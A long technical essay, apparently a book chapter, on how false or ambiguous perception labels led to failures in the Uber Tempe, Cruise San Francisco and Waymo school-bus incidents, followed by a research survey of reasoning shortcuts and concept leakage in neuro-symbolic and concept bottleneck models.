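The table contains no confidence scores or competing classes. The classifier may have ranked "pedestrian" a close second throughout, or given it almost no weight. These cases would point to different faults but produce the same published labels. The table also gives the number of label switches between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact only as "several". It attributes every label to radar or lidar, although classification also used the cameras. Herzberg becomes visible in the forward camera's video only about two seconds before impact, and the table does not show what the camera data contributed to any label.

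Uber may still have had the missing information. The NTSB calls the table's contents "selected parameters" and says it received a comprehensive dataset. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, an earlier factual document from the same investigation, ATG also supplied a playback of the sensor data and later ran that data through newer software. The investigators may have seen scores that they did not publish.

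The final report also leaves unclear why the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. In one passage, the NTSB attributes this to her crossing away from a crosswalk and to a design that did not consider jaywalkers. Elsewhere, it explains that the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking, and that it could predict a crossing for people it consistently classified as pedestrians. This second account explains why a predicted path was missing, but not why the label was wrong. A reader can therefore trace each predicted path to a rule, but cannot determine what caused the labels "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle".

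### Changing labels as a warning

A reader can sometimes detect a false label from the log alone by comparing several lines, though not from a single line. The system classified the same object as a vehicle at 3.9 seconds and as a bicycle at 2.6, so at least one of those labels was false.

Software can make the same check. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) cites the Tempe crash as a reason to write formal requirements for perception. In one example, the system must classify a new object within one second and then keep that class until the object disappears. The paper develops a logic for stating such requirements and a program that tests recorded data against them, in some cases without correct labels to compare against.

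If "other" counts as a class, the labels in the Tempe record violate that requirement early. The label was "other" at 4.6 seconds before impact, one second after first detection, and changed to "vehicle" at 4.2 seconds, three seconds before the system recognised an emergency. A similar check running in the car could have triggered a cautious response, such as slowing down until the label stopped changing.

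But labels also change when nothing is wrong on the road. Hekmatnejad and colleagues give an example from a public driving dataset in which a cyclist's label changes to "pedestrian" within a few images. A car that braked for every such change would produce the false alarms that ATG was trying to avoid. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest relaxing the requirement, for example by requiring the correct class in four images out of five. This kind of check also misses a label that is wrong but steady, so Herzberg's label would have passed if the system had called her a vehicle throughout.

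Researchers worked on such signals both before and after the crash. *Failing to Learn* (2017) used a tracker to look for object detectors' mistakes in video-game footage, since objects should persist from one image to the next. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) lets developers write checks that flag objects that flicker in and out or change class.

Consistency over time can also reveal errors that confidence scores miss. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) tested a tool that ranks suspicious tracks in lidar data. Of its ten highest-ranked candidates per scene, 82 percent were real errors, compared with 42 percent for a method that picked predictions near a confidence threshold. Some of the errors it found had confidence scores as high as 95 percent. *Perceptual Consistency in Video Segmentation* (2021),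 which studied models that label every pixel of a video, offers an explanation: a confidence score reflects what the model computed from one image, while consistency adds information from other images.

The timing of errors matters as well as their number. In simulations from *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car following another vehicle could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if each gap in detection was short. The length of the gaps affected success much more than the overall detection rate did. ATG's system kept detecting Herzberg, but each change of label created a gap in her tracking history, and the labels changed too often for a useful history to build up.

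### The operator, the company and the design of the rules

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system, rather than perception, as the probable cause. It found that she failed to monitor them because her phone, which was streaming a television show, visually distracted her throughout the trip. She looked down towards the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, including from about six seconds to about one second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start a response that prevented the crash.

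The contributing factors the NTSB listed included ATG's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. ATG had no corporate safety division. It had cut the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash, and supervisors rarely reviewed video from the operator-facing cameras. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

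ATG had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its system active, assuming ideal sensors. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and struck her at under 10 mph in the other three.

These findings limit what the crash can show about labels. Unreliable perception was expected in a test vehicle, and the NTSB mainly criticized ATG for having too few safeguards against it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety research, similarly treats the misclassification as one of several failures, alongside disabled emergency braking, an inattentive driver and weak oversight.

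Much of the blame can also go to the rules. Ladkin argued that a competent hazard analysis would have caught the loss of tracking history. That loss left the system with no rule for recognizing that it was on course to hit an object, whatever the object was. Driscoll went further and asked why a car needs to classify obstacles at all, when what matters is whether it must avoid them or can safely run into them, as with blowing snow or plastic bags. *Notes on Uber's "Please take us back" safety plan* identifies the main technical failure as the estimate of Herzberg's velocity rather than her label.

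This criticism is largely right, and explicit rules made the history reset easy to identify as a mistake. But the reset caused harm only because the labels kept changing. A rule based on motion alone would still need perception to link the object's positions correctly over time. Braking for every detected object would again cause false alarms.

### What Uber changed

ATG stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car. By then it had changed all the rules that had mattered in Tempe. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and used them to predict its path. It could also assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. ATG removed action suppression, allowed hard braking even when it could only reduce the force of a collision,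 and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. It also kept Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking active. ATG reported no increase in false alarms at the low test speed.

ATG then ran the crash's sensor data through a September 2018 version of its software. It reported that this version correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, when she was about 88 metres away, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This result came from the company's own simulation, and because the software included other changes as well, the effect of better rules cannot be separated from that of better labels. The result is also weak evidence of how often the new labels were right elsewhere, because the test used only the one scene that everyone had studied.

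ATG published less on that wider matter. *Uber ATG Safety Report* (2018), a commentary on the company's November 2018 safety report, noted that ATG described how it used perception but not how it planned to validate it, apart from road testing and possibly some simulation. It added that other developers also said little about validation. In June 2019, ATG's director of product safety engineering, Kenner (2019), listed "Perception Uncertainty and Capability" among the field's safety challenges. Another developer has since acquired ATG, according to NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

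## Labels that were missing or wrong in the Cruise and Waymo cases

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car in the next lane. The car, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, hit her, stopped, and then drove about 20 feet (6 metres) with her trapped underneath. Cruise's software had correctly labelled her a pedestrian for about 35 seconds before the first collision, whereas Uber's software in Tempe never gave Elaine Herzberg that label. The Cruise software's most harmful errors came later and were about the woman's position.

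Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical causes, and published a redacted version of its report together with a law firm's review of the company's dealings with regulators (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges the two documents' timelines. The table gives the main events, in seconds before (−) or after the car hit the pedestrian.

| Seconds | On the road | In the software |
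|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | She walks towards the junction | Labels her a pedestrian and starts tracking her |
| −4.8 | She is crossing the lane of the other car, a Nissan | Predicts paths for her and the Nissan that could collide |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | Keeps its plan |
| −2.0 | The Nissan carries her forward | Loses track of her, then detects her intermittently |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | Does not brake yet |
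| −0.3 | | Labels her a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | | Detects "occupied space" ahead, brakes and steers |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph | Records a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops | |
| 1.83 | The car moves again, at up to 7.7 mph | Begins to pull over |
| 5.8 | The car is dragging her | Registers a wheel problem and starts to stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest | |

### Why the car pulled over

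After a collision, Cruise's software chose between staying put and pulling out of traffic. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the choice depended on who or what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed. A frontal collision with this woman would have triggered an emergency stop. For a side collision, the software chose a milder response and moved the car to the outermost lane.

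The software located the impact using the pedestrian's tracked position just before contact. At that moment the lidar was detecting little of her except one raised leg, bent outwards towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car when she was in front of it, and recorded a side impact.

The pullover depended on another false fact as well. The car was already in the outermost lane, so it had no need to move. But someone or something had mislabelled the edge of that lane in the car's map, and the software concluded that it had not yet reached an acceptable place to stop. Exponent names the side-impact error as the root cause of the movement and the map error as a contributing factor. In the style of the braking log, and with invented wording, the decision would look like this:

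```
fact     collision(side)
fact     not in_outermost_lane(car)
rule     after a side collision, pull over to the outermost lane
action   pull over
```

The rule was right for its two inputs, but both were false, and nothing in the four lines would lead a reader to suspect either.

The loss of the label "pedestrian" made no difference at this stage. When handling collisions, Cruise's software treated every object that was not a motor vehicle as a vulnerable road user, meaning a person outside a vehicle, even if the object had no label. Exponent therefore concluded that the intermittent classification did not contribute to the pullover. Cruise's default was safer than Uber's, which assumed that an unidentified object would stay where it was. But Cruise seems to have had no similar default for position. The software classified each impact as front, rear, left or right, and the published text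 mentions no "unknown" option. In this case, the software chose a side based on a brief view of one leg.

Koopman also criticises the rule itself. The car waited 0.05 seconds before moving again, although it had just hit something that its software treated as a possible person. Remote staff connected to its cameras and microphones within about five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote help after any collision, even if the car blocks traffic. Such a rule would probably have prevented the dragging whichever side of the car the software registered the impact on, because it depends only on detecting a collision, which the software did correctly.

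The car might also have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before impact would just have prevented contact. She landed in the lane at that moment, so a system that waited for her to land would have needed to react instantly. But the Nissan had struck her 2.1 seconds earlier, in view of the car's cameras. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted to the Nissan's impact, which fits poorly with its own calculation. Its case is stronger for human drivers, who typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

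### Events the software had no name for

The software's predictions 4.8 seconds before impact were consistent with a collision between the Nissan and the pedestrian. But when it planned the car's route, it checked only whether either of them would enter the car's path. In logical notation, it tested statements such as in_path(x) for one object at a time and had no predicate such as will_collide(x, y) for two other road users. A planner with that predicate could have slowed down as a precaution. Cruise staff later said that expecting the car to follow a pedestrian through such a crash was an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that a pedestrian stranded in a traffic lane next to the car was already a sign of danger, whatever happened next.

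The same gap appears after the impact. The left front wheel ran over her at 0.23 seconds and set off the anti-lock brakes. The left side camera showed her feet and lower legs until the car stopped, and the software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. At 3.8 seconds, her body held the car back enough to trigger traction control, which limits wheelspin. These signals all pointed to a person under the car, but the published parts of the software's vocabulary had no term for that.

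The car stopped because its software detected an apparent malfunction, not because it recognised a person. By 5.8 seconds, the left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. The software classed this mismatch as a degraded state, meaning that some part of the car was no longer working properly, and brought the car to a halt three seconds later. Koopman notes that the pullover could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres). Stopping was the right decision, but a log would record a wheel problem and a stop, and someone who had only that log might conclude that the car had a mechanical fault.

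A missing event type is a different problem from a missed object. When perception misses a man in the road, the rules still contain the predicate pedestrian(x), and engineers can test how often perception fails to assert it. If the rules contain no predicate for a person under the car, engineers have no label whose errors they can count. They can add the predicate once they have thought of the event, but they cannot list every event in advance. Koopman suggests a more general condition, that before the car moves after a collision, the position of every vulnerable road user nearby should be unambiguous, including anyone who might be underneath. Such a rule would have kept the car from moving because its system had lost track of a woman who was a few feet away moments before, without requiring the system to work out where she had gone.

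### A recall without a broken part

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Cruise nevertheless recalled the collision detection software in 950 driving systems, filing the recall on 2 November 2023 with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The recall is consistent with Exponent's finding because the software worked as designed, but the design could misjudge a collision with a person lying on the ground.

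Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur with this software once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet driving two million miles a week, roughly Waymo's pace in October 2025, would cover those distances in 5 to 50 weeks. Cruise had described the October 2023 crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, so ordinary driving could hardly have revealed the problem beforehand.

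Cruise reported that the updated software would have kept the car stationary after the impact. The company did not explain whether the update improved the software's estimate of where the impact occurred, changed its response to a side impact, or both. Changing the response could make this mistake harmless without making the estimate more reliable. The recall report does not mention the map error.

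### A false answer from a remote worker

Unlike the Cruise car, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, waited for a human to tell it what had happened, and the human gave it the wrong answer. The main account is NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary page that the agency published on 3 March.

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop in that situation. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent a question to a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed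 the bus, and nobody crashed.

In remote assistance, a person gives the car information or advice without driving it. Here the worker did the job normally done by perception, turning a scene into a label for the software to act on. The order of events strongly suggests that the car proceeded because of the worker's answer, though the NTSB has not yet determined the cause. It also has not published what the worker could see, how long the worker had to answer, or how the car's own perception had classified the scene. The car had stopped before it sent the request, so perception may well have ranked the correct label highest.

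The question combined two statements, school_bus(x) and active_signals(x), so a "No" meant only that at least one was false. The worker may have thought that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off, or may have misread the question or clicked the wrong button. Two separate questions would have narrowed this down and given the software answers to compare with its own labels. If the worker had confirmed that the vehicle was a school bus but said its signals were off, while the cameras were detecting flashing red lights, the car could have stayed where it was and asked again.

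### The fault behind the December recall

Waymo had already recalled its software over a different fault involving school buses. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December, the company explained that its cars are designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The software could determine that a car stopped for a bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would then drive on to clear the way.

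This feature had existed for some time without causing the problem. The problem began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. The new predictions sometimes led the system to conclude that it was in the way when it should have stayed put. Waymo does not specify how much of this logic consists of written rules, but the case illustrates a general risk in hybrid systems. A rule that has worked for years can start to produce wrong results when engineers replace the component that supplies its facts, even if the rule itself stays the same.

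According to Waymo, the updated software no longer prioritises clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus with active signals. This appears to change the order of priorities rather than the predictions. The change is sensible, because a mistaken prediction that the car is blocking the bus can no longer cause it to move. But the car's behaviour now depends even more on recognising a school bus with active signals, and on 12 January the remote worker wrongly denied that there was one. The update could therefore have worked as intended without preventing the event on East Oltorf Street.

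### Recording where each fact came from

If a rule log listed only facts, rules and actions, the two Waymo faults would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary perception error. The log for 12 January might contain a fact such as "no school bus with active signals" and the action "proceed". An engineer reading this would probably suspect the camera network and might collect thousands more pictures of school buses to retrain it. Retraining would not correct a mistake by a worker in Michigan who had a poor view or misunderstood the question.

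The engineer needs the fact's provenance, a record of whether it came from a sensor, a particular version of a model, a map, a person or a default setting. The false facts in these cases came from four sources.

| Event | False fact | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, October 2023 | The impact was on the side | Object track based on lidar |
| Cruise, October 2023 | The car was not yet in the outermost lane | Map |
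| Waymo, autumn 2025 | The car should move to clear the way | Predictions about other road users |
| Waymo, January 2026 | There was no school bus with active signals | Remote worker |

Each source has its own error rate and needs a different repair. A remote worker may be better than a network at recognising an unusual vehicle but worse at noticing a small flashing light on a delayed video. If the log doesn't distinguish their answers, nobody can later calculate how often either is right. When a person gives the answer, the log also has to include the exact question, because a "No" can't be interpreted without it.

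Recording where each fact came from helps investigators look for the cause of an incident and helps engineers decide which sources may overrule which. A cautious rule could let a remote worker's answer stop a car at any time but require a second confirmation before the answer releases a car that has stopped for a possible school bus. Naming the worker in the Austin log would not by itself have kept the car from passing the bus, because a fact can be wrong even when its source is recorded.

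### The state of the Waymo investigations

NHTSA opened its first investigation on 17 October 2025, after media reports that a Waymo car in Atlanta had stopped for a school bus and then driven around it while students were getting off. The agency judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already occurred, partly because of the distance the fleet was covering (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). By 24 November, the Austin school district had documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop operating while students were travelling to and from school, according to an email from NHTSA to Waymo (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

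Waymo declined to suspend service. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company considered its recent software changes sufficient. It had finished installing them on 17 November, before it filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles. But the incidents continued, and Education Week (2026) put the Austin total at 23 by the time the NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January.

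On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that NHTSA will also look for the causes of the incidents that followed the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which quotes the agency's filing, adds that NHTSA closed its earlier investigation in favour of this one and is keeping the incident total confidential. Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March. Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB had announced a conclusion by mid-November.

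NHTSA found that most of the incidents it identified came after the update, so the update did not end them, but it may still have made them less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while almost a year has passed since the update. If, hypothetically, 20 incidents had occurred in those two months and 30 in the next ten, most would have come after the update even though the monthly number fell from ten to three. Measuring the update's effect would require the total number of incidents, their dates and the number of times Waymo cars met a stopped school bus, none of which is public in full.

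### How far incident records can be trusted

The published counts differ because they cover different things. The Austin district counted 19 incidents, and later 23, using cameras on its buses. Waymo's recall report lists 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025 that the company linked to the fault it was repairing. A district without bus cameras would report few incidents, however often cars passed its buses. More attention from regulators and the press after October 2025 may also have raised the number of reports.

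The public record on Cruise is detailed but incomplete. The company blacked out large parts of Exponent's report, including most of the description of how perception worked and the tables that appear to set out the responses to different collisions. Exponent also relied on data and explanations from Cruise. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present the company in the most favourable light possible. Cruise's recall report supports that caution. It says the car "braked aggressively" before contact, but Exponent's data show that the car slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph before the impact and braked hard afterwards.

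Even an accurate recording can mislead if it ends too soon. Minutes after the crash, the car sent Cruise a 14-second video that showed the collision but not the drag. That night the company's press staff drafted a statement for reporters saying that the car had stopped completely immediately after the impact. They did not yet know this was false. A 45-second video that included the drag became available several hours later. Anyone relying on a log that stopped at 1.8 seconds would have made the same mistake.

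The sources also leave much of these systems' architecture unclear. Exponent describes Cruise's prediction component as a deep learning model, but the visible text does not show whether the collision responses were hand-written rules, a lookup table or something else. The published accounts of the Waymo events give even less detail about how perception, the remote worker's answer and the driving policy fit together. Cruise, Exponent and Waymo all describe the systems as software acting on labels, so it is reasonable to treat them that way, but this evidence is not enough to attribute a particular rule to either company.

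Investigated events also cannot show how reliable a label usually is. Suppose two fleets each judge a million times that a school bus has its signals off. One fleet is wrong 100 times and the other 10,000 times. Investigators then examine ten illegal passes from each fleet, all caused by this error. In both sets of files the label is false ten times out of ten, although the error is a hundred times as common in one fleet as in the other. The files include only decisions that went badly enough for someone to notice, so they omit correct labels and false ones that did no harm. Incident records are good evidence that a kind of failure can happen, and often of how it happened. Estimating how often it happens requires checking a sample of ordinary decisions against what was really on the road.

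## When a symbol does not mean what its name says

Uber's software wrongly labeled Elaine Herzberg a "bicycle", but it presumably still used that label mostly for bicycles. A hybrid system can have a deeper fault, in which a symbol such as pedestrian(x) has come to stand for something other than pedestrians. The system can still give correct answers even though its rules use symbols with misleading names.

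This fault arises mainly when engineers train the network through the rules. Labelling every object in every training image is expensive, so they may supply only the rules and the correct final answer for each image, such as "stop". Training adjusts the network until the rules derive that answer from its symbols, but no step checks whether those symbols match the image. A program written in the DeepProbLog language learns to read handwritten digits this way, from their sums alone.

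### Two wrong symbols and a right answer

The smallest example uses two pictures, each showing a 0 or a 1. The network outputs a symbol for each picture, c1 and c2. A fixed rule then computes their exclusive-or, y = c1 ⊕ c2, which is 1 if the symbols differ and 0 if they match. The training examples give only y. Suppose the network learns to call every 0 a 1 and every 1 a 0.

| Pictures | Correct answer | Network's symbols | Answer from the rule |
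|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

All four answers are right and all eight symbols are wrong. For a 0 followed by a 1, the log would be:

```
fact     c1 = 1
fact     c2 = 0
rule     y = c1 xor c2
answer   y = 1
```

A reader can confirm that the answer is correct and follows from the facts, but neither check reveals the swap. More training on the same kind of example cannot correct the swap either, because the network already gets every example right.

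Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. To define it, let g be the true concepts in an image and β(g) the answer that the rules derive from them. Let α be the map from the true concepts to the ones the network outputs, so that in the example α(g1, g2) = (1 − g1, 1 − g2). Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, define a reasoning shortcut as a map that the network is able to learn and that meets two conditions:

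- α(g) ≠ g for at least one combination of concepts g
- β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in the training data

They also count the shortcuts in this example. A network that looks at both pictures together could map the four possible pairs to pairs in 4⁴ = 256 ways. The answers stay right as long as it maps matching pairs to matching pairs and differing pairs to differing pairs, which leaves two options for each of the four, or 16 maps. One is the intended map, and the other 15 are shortcuts. If the network has to read each picture separately, the only remaining shortcut is the double swap. If the rule is also changed from exclusive-or to ordinary addition, a network that reads each picture separately has no shortcuts, because only two 0s add up to 0 and only two 1s add up to 2.

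The number of maps that fit the training answers grows quickly with the number of concepts. If M different combinations of concept values produce the same answer, that answer multiplies the number of maps by Mᴹ. For the exclusive-or of three bits, four combinations produce each answer, so 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 maps fit, and all but one are wrong.

### Pedestrians encoded as red lights

The standard driving example comes from *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023). A car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If the network outputs red_light for both and never outputs pedestrian, the rule still gives "stop" whenever it should, so training does not penalize the network for confusing the two. If a woman crosses while the car's light is green, the car stops for her, but the log records a red light as the reason.

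That explanation is false, but the car behaves well until engineers reuse the network in an ambulance. The ambulance may pass red lights in an emergency, provided that no pedestrian is on the road. With the same woman ahead, as obj17, its log could be:

```
fact     emergency
fact     red_light(obj17)
rule     in an emergency, go if there is no pedestrian
action   go
```

The new rule is sensible and the engine applies it correctly, but the ambulance drives at the woman because the network has no separate category for pedestrians. An ordinary detector misses some pedestrians, perhaps in rain or at a distance, while this one would miss all of them even in perfect conditions. Nobody could tell this from the car's record of always stopping for people.

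In the exclusive-or example, an engineer who discovered the swap could fix it by exchanging the names 0 and 1. Renaming would not help with the driving network, because that network has merged two things into one symbol.

A shortcut may also do harm even when the task stays the same. In *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) compared neuro-symbolic programs with purely neural models on images and audio. They found that models that had learned shortcuts could be as accurate as others but were more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which deliberately alter the input to cause an error.

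### When shortcuts arise and how often

Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to the rules, the training data, the training objective and the network's design. The rules can cause shortcuts because some accept many combinations of symbols. Marra and colleagues give an extreme example in which the only rule is that the digits in two pictures add up to the digit in a third. A network can satisfy this rule by labelling every picture 0.

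Suppose a network learns to read pictures of digits from an addition task. If its only training examples are 2 + 3 = 5 and 4 + 5 = 9, it could read the first pair as 4 and 1 and the second as 3 and 6, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 3 + 5 = 8 to the training data leaves only the correct reading of each digit. To get the first new sum right, the network must read the picture of a 5 as 5, and the other examples then determine 4, 3 and 2.

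More data does not always help, however. In their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of system on every possible combination of concepts: DeepProbLog; the Semantic Loss, which penalises a network for outputs that break the rules; and Logic Tensor Networks, which convert the rules into graded truth values. For each system and task, they collected 30 models that fitted the training answers almost perfectly. On the exclusive-or of three bits, every model had learned a shortcut. On sums of two handwritten digits, the share of models that had learned one was 96.7 percent for DeepProbLog, 82.9 percent for the Semantic Loss and 100 percent for Logic Tensor Networks.

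Making the network process each concept separately reduced all these figures to zero, but whether this works depends on the task. A network that reads one bit at a time can still swap 0 and 1 in the two-bit version, though with three bits, swapping them all gives the wrong answer. Separate processing also failed in another test with incomplete data, where training covered only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. On F1, a measure of accuracy that here runs from 0 to 100, the systems scored between 85 and 99 on the sums but no higher than 0.3 on the digits themselves.

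The most realistic test used BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions. The researchers used only DeepProbLog here, because it alone guarantees that the actions obey the rules.

| What training used | F1 for actions | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct actions | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Correct actions, and a term that spreads predictions across concept values | 72.1 | 48.1 |
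| Correct actions and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| All of these | 68.3 | 61.7 |

Shortcuts probably do not fully explain the low score of 39.4. Recognising 21 features of a street scene is hard, and even with concept labels the score reached only about 60. The gap of about 21 points between the two scores is a better guide to what the network failed to learn because the actions did not require it. Anyone who chose between these models by their actions alone would pick one of the two with the worst concept scores.

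These are research systems, and Marconato and colleagues write in their 2026 overview that it is hard to gauge how often shortcuts occur in real applications. Before training, engineers can use a tool called countrss to estimate the number of shortcuts from the rules and the data. Determining exactly whether a task is free of shortcuts is harder. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) proved in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* that this problem is coNP-complete. No known method solves such problems in time that grows only as a fixed power of their size.

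### Extra tasks, anchors and ensembles

Training the network on another task can remove shortcuts if the wrong meanings would give wrong answers on that task. Reading a 2 and a 3 as a 4 and a 1 leaves the sum at 5 but changes the product from 6 to 4. In the 2023 experiments, systems that learned three pairs of digits from their sums alone scored 0 for recognising the digits. Systems trained on products alone scored between 37.6 and 78.1, and those trained on both sums and products scored between 98.3 and 99.8.

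Outside arithmetic, a suitable second task may be hard to find. In the driving example, the ambulance rule would work if training included some emergencies with pedestrians on the road and others with only a red light. Engineers could also add a rule that a light cannot be red and green at once. A network that labeled the woman as a red light while the real light was green would then break that rule.

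Several papers from 2026 try to settle meanings with less information. If two digits from 1 to 9 add up to 10, nine pairs are possible, and the sum doesn't favour any of them. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) resolves this ambiguity by using one labelled image of each digit as an anchor for what the digit looks like. This assumes that examples of a concept resemble each other, which is more plausible for digits than for street scenes. According to the 2026 overview, such anchoring prevents all shortcuts on the digit tasks but not on BDD-OIA. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) instead adds background knowledge about how concepts relate, as a preference rather than a strict rule. This knowledge can help only if it distinguishes the concepts that the answers leave ambiguous.

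When a symbol's meaning remains ambiguous, a system can at least expose the ambiguity. In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) train several networks in turn, requiring each to get the answers right while disagreeing with the earlier ones about the concepts. One network may call both pedestrians and red lights "red light", while another calls both "pedestrian". Averaging their outputs gives each of these labels a score of about 0.5, but the networks still agree about green lights. A low score therefore marks a concept whose meaning the training data did not determine.

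A single network gives little warning of this kind. On a digit task in which the data fixed only the meaning of 0, DeepProbLog got at least 90 percent of the sums right but only about 43 percent of the digits. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.02 for the sums and 0.69 for the digits, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ensemble reduced the digit error to 0.37. On the dashcam images, it reduced the concept error from 0.84 to 0.58. These are large improvements, but the remaining errors are still large. The benefit disappears if the software turns a score of 0.5 into the bare fact pedestrian(obj17).

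The ensemble is perhaps more useful for choosing what people should label. In a task with coloured shapes, Marconato and colleagues requested labels for the objects the ensemble was least certain about. After 50 requests, it recognised more than 90 percent of the concepts correctly. When they chose objects at random or by a single network's uncertainty, accuracy levelled off at about 75 percent. This method requires training several networks instead of one, although five to ten were enough.

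### Information that leaks through a concept

Concept bottleneck models, which compute an answer from named concepts, can have a separate fault, called leakage, even when every concept is accurate. They often pass on a graded value such as 0.85 instead of a yes or no, and that value can carry information unrelated to the concept. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" and uses it to predict "male".

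Suppose that two species of bird are equally common and that half of each have a striped chest, so stripes don't help to identify the species. A network could output 0.95 for striped birds of species A, 0.85 for striped birds of species B and 0.10 for unstriped birds. With a threshold of 0.5, it is right about the stripes every time. But the second stage can use the exact values to identify the species of every striped bird. An explanation that a bird was classified as species A because of its striped chest would then give the wrong reason.

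*CBM-Bench* (2026) measures this with a concept-to-label leakage score. For a concept with true value c and predicted value ĉ, and an answer y, the score is

max(0, I(ĉ, y)/H(y) − I(c, y)/H(y)).

H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer before knowing the concept, and I is how much knowing the concept reduces that uncertainty. For the birds, H(y) is 1 bit. The true concept removes none of this uncertainty, while the predicted value identifies the species of half the birds and so removes 0.5 bits on average, which gives a score of 0.5.

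*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares leakage in four designs, averaged over their concepts. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052. Two designs with richer concept values scored higher. Concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers, scored 0.098, and a probabilistic version scored 0.108. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small difference between the last two may be due to chance.

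The fourth design scored only 0.002 for leakage because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concepts therefore have little opportunity to leak, but they also do not explain the answer. A low leakage score is reassuring only if the model uses its concepts to make the decision.

Leakage is hard to notice because it does not make the answers worse, and measures of it are still being developed. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested their measure mainly on artificial data and found that its stability depended on the classifier used to estimate it.

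A simple remedy is to pass on only a yes or no, as in the hard concept bottleneck models that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. This would reduce the score for the birds from 0.5 to zero. Some leakage could survive if the network's yes-or-no mistakes follow a pattern, for instance if it wrongly reports stripes only for species A.

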